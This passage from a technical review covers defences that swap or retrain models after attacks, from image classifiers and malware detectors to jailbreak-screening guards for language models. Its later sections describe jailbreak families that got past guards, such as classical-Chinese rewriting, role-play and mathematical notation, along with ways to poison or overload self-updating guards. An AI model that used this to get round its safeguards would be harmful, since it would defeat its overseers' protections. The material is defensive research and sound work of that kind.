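Choosing the replacement carefully helps a lot after the first theft, when only 7 per cent of attacks succeed. Later versions are weaker because the attacker can combine all the versions stolen so far. An example built on one version alone fooled another only 19 per cent of the time on average, with no clear increase along the series. An attacker who sent only examples that had fooled all seven stolen versions succeeded more often, 84 per cent of the time without the filter and 28 per cent with it.

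Each replacement after a theft is therefore less effective than the last, unlike regular replacement of models that never leak, such as those in Morphence's pools. An operator who expects several thefts gains more from making thefts rarer than from preparing many replacement versions.

Training the 50 CIFAR-10 candidates and choosing eight of them would take about 11 hours on one graphics card, based on Ding and colleagues' timings. That is far too slow for a system that changes models every 1,000 queries, but acceptable for one that changes models after a theft, especially if the operator prepares the candidates in advance. They found that testing the method on ImageNet would take too much computation.

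### What hiding the defence is worth

An operator could also try to hide what kind of model is in service. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured the value of hiding whether the model has any defence against adversarial examples. They tried nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers, some of them defended, mainly by robust training.

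Attacks generally worked better when the surrogate matched the target. For one attack on ImageNet, called VNI-FGSM, the models misclassified these shares of images:

| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the operator announces that the model is defended, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.4 per cent. An operator who keeps the choice secret does best by using an ordinary model about 21.5 per cent of the time. The expected error rate is then 36.1 per cent whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so secrecy lowers the error rate by about a third of a percentage point.

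Fenaux and colleagues tested nine attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, giving 18 cases. Hiding the defence lowered the error rate by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points in 11 cases and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, hiding the defence lowered the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10. They conclude that openness can harm security, but the harm they measured is very small.

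Keeping secret whether a model is defended helps the operator little here, because the attacker can usually guess correctly. Operators do best to defend their models most or all of the time, so attackers do well to assume that they have. A wrong guess would help the operator much more. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the VNI-FGSM attack caused an error rate of 29.5 per cent when the attacker used a defended surrogate and 15.7 per cent with an ordinary one.

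Magika's key is a more useful secret because the attacker can't guess it or cover the possibilities with a few surrogates. The method can be public. Nasr and colleagues released the code for their defence alongside Magika's, and in their test with 512 surrogates they assumed that the attacker had the defence code.

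## Retraining on new data: malware detectors and language-model guards

Morphence, DeepMTD and Sardino make each new generation of models without using anything from the attacks on the last one. Adding those attacks to the training data may remove the weakness they exploited, so that fewer of them work on the new models. To do this, the operator has to find out which inputs were attacks, label them correctly and train a new model before the attacker has done much damage.

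### MTDroid and the samples it missed

*MTDroid* (Zhou et al., 2024) detects Android malware using several kinds of model, including neural networks, a decision tree and a support vector machine. Each kind trains on a different part of the data, so the models are less likely to share weaknesses. The system then makes variants of each model, using extra training data in which half the malware is adversarial. It tests the variants, keeps the best of each kind and decides by majority vote.

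When its query count or failure count triggers a renewal, MTDroid redistributes the old training data and the incoming apps among its models and retrains them all in the background. Zhou and colleagues report that it resisted a wide range of attacks better than earlier detectors on three datasets. According to Ryan and colleagues, increasing the number of variants per model from one to ten made MTDroid more robust but less accurate on ordinary apps. They could not tell whether anyone had checked that the altered malware still worked.

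Their objection that MTDroid has no way to label incoming apps matters most in live use. In the experiments, an app counted as malware if at least five antivirus scanners flagged it and as harmless if none did. An operator could send new apps to the same scanners, but malware that none of them recognised yet would count as harmless. If the detector labelled new apps itself, every malicious app that fooled it would enter the training data as harmless. Retraining might then make the next generation more likely to accept such apps.

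### Monthly updates with correct labels

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tested a detector that does get correct labels. It converts Windows programs into images and classifies the images. Each month it trains on a fixed set of malware from March to May 2024, plus 500 labelled harmful and harmless files from the current month. Li and colleagues tested it on the following month's malware. They did this five times, from July to December. In each test month, 35 to 50 per cent of the malware families had not appeared the month before.

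They used two attacks, PGD and MalGuise. PGD uses the model's parameters to make small changes to the image, and the changed image may no longer correspond to a working program. MalGuise changes the program itself without affecting what it does. It tries up to about 240 versions, guided by the detector's score.

Monthly updates alone did not protect against PGD, which succeeded every time in every month. MalGuise succeeded only 13 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to the detector's design, since MalGuise got past a different detector more than 90 per cent of the time. They then added adversarial training to each update.

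| Adversarial examples used in training | PGD success | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware detected | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, on the new month's malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, on old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.4 |

Training against one attack did nothing against the other, and did not reliably protect against a stronger version of the same attack. With the detector set to flag 2 per cent of harmless files, PGD succeeded 70 per cent of the time when it could change each pixel four times as much as in training. Training on the larger changes cut this to 9 per cent, but the detector then found only about 58 per cent of unaltered malware. Li and colleagues suggest running two models, one trained against each attack, and flagging a file if either model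 flags it as malware. They have not tested this, and it would probably cause more false alarms.

The MalGuise figures are less certain than those for PGD. To compare the detectors fairly, Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine versions in the study had recognised, which left 54 files in one case. They also generated new attacks against each model, so the results measure resistance to new attacks but not how often attacks made for an earlier version still work on a later one.

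Producing five hundred labels a month takes considerable work, because an expert has to take each program apart or run it in isolation. With fewer labels, the detector became unusable at low false-alarm rates.

### Robustness lost in an update

A new model can also be vulnerable where the old one was not. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, measured this by attacking both models separately on the same *m* images. They count the images on which the attack fails against the old model and succeeds against the new one:

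RNF = (1/*m*) Σ<sub>j</sub> 𝟙[ *f*<sub>old</sub>(*x*<sub>j</sub>′) = *y*<sub>j</sub> and *f*<sub>new</sub>(*x*<sub>j</sub>″) ≠ *y*<sub>j</sub> ].

RNF stands for robustness negative flips. Here *x*<sub>j</sub>′ is the strongest altered version of image *j* that the attack finds against the old model, *x*<sub>j</sub>″ is the strongest it finds against the new one, and 𝟙 is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

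Angioni and colleagues took seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers trained for robustness and treated each pair as an old model and its replacement. Even when the new model was more robust on average, roughly 2 to 6 per cent of images became vulnerable.

Attacks succeeded on 41.55 per cent of images before one update and 40.65 per cent after it. The net change was small because 6.3 per cent of images became vulnerable while 7.2 per cent became resistant. An attacker who had failed with 100 images against the old model could expect to succeed with about 11 of them against the new one. The survival rate doesn't include these new successes, because it follows only examples that already worked. The seven classifiers came from different research groups, so an operator who retrains a single design might see smaller changes.

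Angioni and colleagues tried to limit the loss by fine-tuning the new model to minimise

γ*L* + α*D*<sub>new</sub> + β*D*<sub>old</sub>,

where the three weights add up to 1. *L* is the error on adversarial examples. *D*<sub>new</sub> measures how far the answers move from those of the new model before fine-tuning, and *D*<sub>old</sub> how far they are from the old model's answers, counting only examples that the old model classified correctly. Over the ten updates with the largest losses, this reduced the average share of newly vulnerable images only from 4.9 to 4.7 per cent. An earlier method designed to preserve accuracy on ordinary images raised it to 16 per cent, so an update that users experience as an improvement can leave the system much easier to attack.

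The remedy may conflict with the aim of making each generation different from the last. It copies the old model only where that model was right, but Angioni and colleagues did not measure whether this makes old adversarial examples more likely to still fool the new one.

### Learning a jailbreak from one example

Many companies use a separate classifier, called a guard, to screen users' prompts to a language model and the model's answers. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse, must also get past the guard. Retraining the guard takes much less compute than retraining the language model. The operator can also tell from a harmful answer that a prompt got past the guard, which is evidence that the operator of a malware detector lacks.

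Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assume that the operator can recognise such answers after the model has sent them. They gave the defence as little as one successful example from each of six families of jailbreak. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variants per family, with the same approach but different harmful requests. The researchers trained an existing guard, Llama Guard 2, on these variants and an equal number of harmless prompts, then tested it in front of three language models.

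Retraining on one example per family cut the success rate of new jailbreaks of the same kind by 99.6 per cent, and that of unfamiliar variants, such as the same approach with a different encoding, by 93.6 per cent. Morphence's new pools, which were not trained on the attack, still misclassified about 79 per cent of the old CIFAR-10 examples. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the gap suggests that training on an attack can help far more than changing the model at random.

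The generated variants account for much of the gain. When Peng and colleagues trained the guard only on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, 12 per cent of attacks succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3 per cent when they used all the variants. They also had a language model write text-matching rules to block the jailbreaks, which worked well against familiar attacks but lost more of their effect on unfamiliar ones.

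Peng and colleagues chose the unfamiliar variants themselves, whereas an adaptive attacker would test new ideas against the retrained guard. They acknowledge that someone who knew the method might find attacks that exploit it.

Anthropic, where several of these researchers worked, later trained guards on examples that a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). When a new threat appears, the operator can change the rules and generate new data.

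*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes the second generation, for which the developers also changed what the guard reads. The earlier system judged the language model's output in isolation, and some jailbreaks exploited this. The new one reads the output together with the conversation. This gives it information that retraining could not have given the old design. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers as detailed as an unguarded model's to all eight harmful test questions. This result does not rule out attacks that work on some of the questions.

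### A guard that labels its own training data

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested whether a guard could keep up with new jailbreaks without further human labelling. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from ten months of 2023. A guard trained on the first month missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later.

They then retrained the guard every week, using its own answers as labels. With the threshold set to flag 0.1 per cent of harmless prompts, the share of jailbreaks it missed fell from about 4 to 0.3 per cent. Retraining with correct labels for every prompt did not reduce that share any further.

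This result seems to contradict the worry about MTDroid, but Piet and colleagues explain that retraining worked because jailbreaks changed slowly. Suppose 100 prompts in one week use a new jailbreak. If the guard detects 90 of them, most of the new labels are right and the next version will probably detect more. If it detects only 10, the other 90 enter the training data labelled as harmless, and the next version may do worse.

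The jailbreaks in the data were also likely to change slowly. About 3,000 of them were made by randomly picking one of 76 templates from a single website, with popular templates picked more often, and adding a harmful request. The requests varied, but the same templates recurred. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the guard or adapt to it.

Piet and colleagues added a second check for sudden changes, one that doesn't depend on the guard's answers. If a prompt produces a harmful response, the system replaces the request inside it with ten other harmful requests and tests whether those work too. A prompt that works for several unrelated kinds of harmful request is probably a jailbreak. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, this check missed 4.1 per cent of jailbreaks, far more than the retrained guard, but it caught some new attacks that the guard missed. The researchers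 recommend using it to alert human analysts, since it raises too many false alarms to retrain a guard automatically.

### Six updates to a guard in service

The fullest account of a guard that learns from live attacks comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six updates to the company's guard between April and June 2026. Some addressed new forms of jailbreak, and others addressed harmful subjects that the guard had not been trained on.

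For each update, staff confirm the threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models write about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless. For a new subject such as gambling, the harmless ones are requests for legitimate information on the same subject, so the guard can't simply block the topic. The system keeps every sample that the current guard misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, and some easier ones. It then trains a new guard from the original base model on all the data collected so far. If an update goes badly, the operator can return to the previous version.

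The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a guard misses harmful prompts or blocks harmless ones.

| Threat, in order of update | Original guard | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
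| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Each update worked against the threat it targeted but helped only a little against later ones. Li and colleagues found the same limit in malware detectors, where training against one attack gave no protection against another. The guard also did well on published jailbreaks that Sangfor had not trained it on, but these were of the same three kinds as those in the table.

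Updates can also reduce false refusals. The original guard blocked 67 per cent of harmless role-play prompts, and the version trained on role-play blocked under 2 per cent.

Before deployment, the new guard must score at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Each guard is compared only with the previous version, so in principle its score on the same threat could fall by 5 points at every update. In this series the losses stayed small, though the average can stay steady even when the new guard has started to miss individual prompts.

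Ming and colleagues report that the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats over this period. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, and staff took over. Ming and colleagues do not report how long it took attackers to get past an updated guard with a new version of the same technique.

### Delay and poisoning

An update takes Sangfor 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by the older manual process, not counting the time before anyone notices the threat. Unlike a query budget, retraining after a successful attack doesn't interrupt the attacker's search for that attack. An attacker who sends one prompt a minute can also use a working jailbreak 960 times in 16 hours. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend rapid response mainly where a single failure does little harm.

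Automatic triggers can shorten the delay but may miss the threat. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that retrains when it detects prompts unlike its training data. The guard typically reached its best defence rate after two training steps and lost almost no accuracy on familiar prompts. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on the two kinds of misinformation, the trigger never fired, because the prompts looked like ordinary text.

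Retraining on live traffic also lets attackers influence the next model, an attack known as poisoning. If a guard labels its own data, an attacker could send many copies of a jailbreak that already works, so the next version learns to treat it as harmless. An attacker could also try to get harmless prompts labelled as attacks, which would make the next version refuse honest users. Piet and colleagues saw no such self-reinforcing errors, but their data included no attempts to cause them.

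Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation partly to make poisoning harder, though they did not test it against an attacker. It should work best against false labels, because staff check the examples before any training starts. However, Sangfor's system refers any group of at least 30 similar and unusual prompts to its staff, so an attacker could overload them by repeatedly sending new groups of strange but harmless prompts, leaving less time for real attacks.
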